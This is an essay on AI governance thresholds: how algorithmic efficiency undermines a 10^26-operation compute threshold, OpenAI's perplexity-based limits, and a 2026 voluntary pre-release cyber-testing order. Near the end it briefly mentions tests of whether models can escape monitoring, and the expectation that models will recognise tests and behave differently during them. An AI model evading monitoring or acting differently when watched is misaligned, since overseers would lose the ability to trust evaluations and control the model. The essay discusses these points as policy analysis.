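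The table assumes exactly threefold, starting when the order set its threshold at 10^26 operations. It also uses Heim and Koessler's figures of $70 million for a run of that size and 2.1 years for computing per dollar to double.

| Years after the order | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model from year 0 | Cost of matching it | Year-0 operations that a new 10^26 run is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
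| 0 | 10^26 | $70 million | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $17 million | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $4 million | 9 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1 million | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $230,000 | 8.1 × 10^27 |

After three years, a developer could spend about $1 million to match the smallest model the drafters had thought worth reporting, using 1/27 of the threshold compute. The largest unreported model would be equivalent to one trained three years earlier with more than a hundred times GPT-4's estimated compute.

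To hold the threshold at one level of capability, a regulator would have to divide it by three every year. To keep it ahead of the largest runs, the regulator would have to multiply it by four every year, if their compute grows at that rate. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be 3.7 × 10^24 in the first case and 6.4 × 10^27 in the second.

The best reply came from Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, who pointed out in a November 2023 paper on computing efficiency that better methods also help the developers with the most compute. Large developers should therefore reach new and dangerous abilities first, which gives governments time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about two years to match the leader's current model. On this view, a regulator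 mainly needs to watch the leaders, and cheap copies of old models matter less because society has had a warning.

The reply is convincing if the leaders are above the threshold. If they are below it, the government gets no warning from them either.

Of the reasons for choosing compute, sparing small developers depends least on progress in methods. At the prices in the table, a run of 10^26 operations would still cost about $26 million after three years, more than most universities and startups could spend. A fixed threshold would therefore continue to exempt them, but they would be able to do much more while staying below it.

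### Leading models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had stayed under the threshold of 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He thought algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability.

Anthropic's low total already included reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, which backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. The same models would be further below the threshold under the pretraining-only count that Heim and Koessler recommended.

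This is less surprising if training methods become three times as efficient each year. Matching a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 would then have taken about 1.4 × 10^27 operations with the methods of October 2023, more than 60 times GPT-4's estimated compute. The order's drafters would have wanted to know about such a model, but Anthropic would not have had to report it even if their interim threshold had still applied.

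The evidence is limited to one company, and other developers may be less efficient. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong comment, noted that Anthropic's largest models might well have used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold would still have covered the company's most powerful products, though not every model that set a record when it came out.

It is a bigger problem for the idea of monitoring data centres. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations needs about 22,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, half as many as a run of 10^26 needs. backslashN worried that plans for international agreements assume dangerous training needs clusters big enough to monitor, and that this may soon stop being true.

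Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a company needs a great deal of compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, even if the final run that uses those methods is fairly small. A regulator who wants to know which company is likely to lead would therefore learn more from a company's total compute than from the size of any one run.

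### Perplexity in place of compute

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare models by perplexity, which is another form of the loss in scaling laws. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.7 gives the right next token a typical probability of about 50 percent, and a lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki said to expect "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

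Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it accounts for better training methods. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the operations, training compute falls but the model's perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

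OpenAI also published the scores of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen seven times faster since then, by about 0.156 a year. If this change came from better methods, a compute threshold could have missed it.

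But perplexity measures only pretraining. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan objected that a limit on loss alone would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

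Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.50. The second company seems far ahead, though the models are equally good. Davidmanheim raised this because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies would still have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of their training data.

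Perplexity would also be harder than compute for a government to use. A developer can forecast it from smaller runs but cannot know it before training, and outsiders cannot check it by looking at chips. OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the use of perplexity on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's 2023 proposals had left the same details open for compute.

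Radar Digital reports that Anthropic returned to testing in its counterproposal, which would combine tests of finished models' abilities and of whether they can escape monitoring with measurements of how much AI contributes to building new AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes.

### Testing for cyber ability before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The scheme is aimed at the systems with the greatest cyber abilities, and officials cannot use it to approve or block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The order also provides for classified benchmarks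 for advanced models (Mullick, 2026, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*).

The usual objection to capability tests in 2023 was that they did not exist or were not good enough. A government that writes its own benchmarks and asks for a month with each model evidently thinks the tests are now worth running. Testing for cyber ability is also much closer to the actual worry than counting training operations, and a very efficient model could not avoid the test by using little compute.

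The order does not solve the timing problem, though. A review just before release comes too late to protect a model from theft during training or to affect how the developer uses it internally. Someone also has to decide which models to test without knowing the results. Under a voluntary scheme with a handful of companies, officials can ask for the newest models, but a binding law would need a criterion that a company could apply to itself.

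The administration has not made its criterion public. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. By then the White House had also announced an order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry, and the vice president had praised cooperation with companies as an alternative to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The 10^26 threshold had its faults, but any company could read it and work out whether it applied.

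### The reasons that still hold

A drafter starting again in late 2026 would still have good reason to use compute to decide when duties begin. It remains the only measure in these proposals that a developer can calculate before training, since capability tests need a finished model, and the easiest for outsiders to verify if they can see the records.

The claim that a particular number of operations marks the start of danger, or of the frontier, has not held up. It was defensible in 2023 as a temporary guess, which is how the order's drafters treated it, but it looks much worse in a statute that nobody updates. If methods keep improving threefold each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability will fall by two-thirds each year, so any fixed threshold, including 10^26, will become outdated.

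The case against capability tests has also changed. The tests are now mature enough to use at release, but they may not keep improving. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it. This is a reason to keep some measure that does not depend on the model's behaviour.

A threshold based on a company's total compute might work better than one based on a single training run. A rule could cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI development each year, and require it to secure and test each major model, however few operations its training took. The rule would still exempt small developers but would cover an efficient company such as Anthropic. It would miss a dangerous model from a small laboratory, as the order's general threshold would have.
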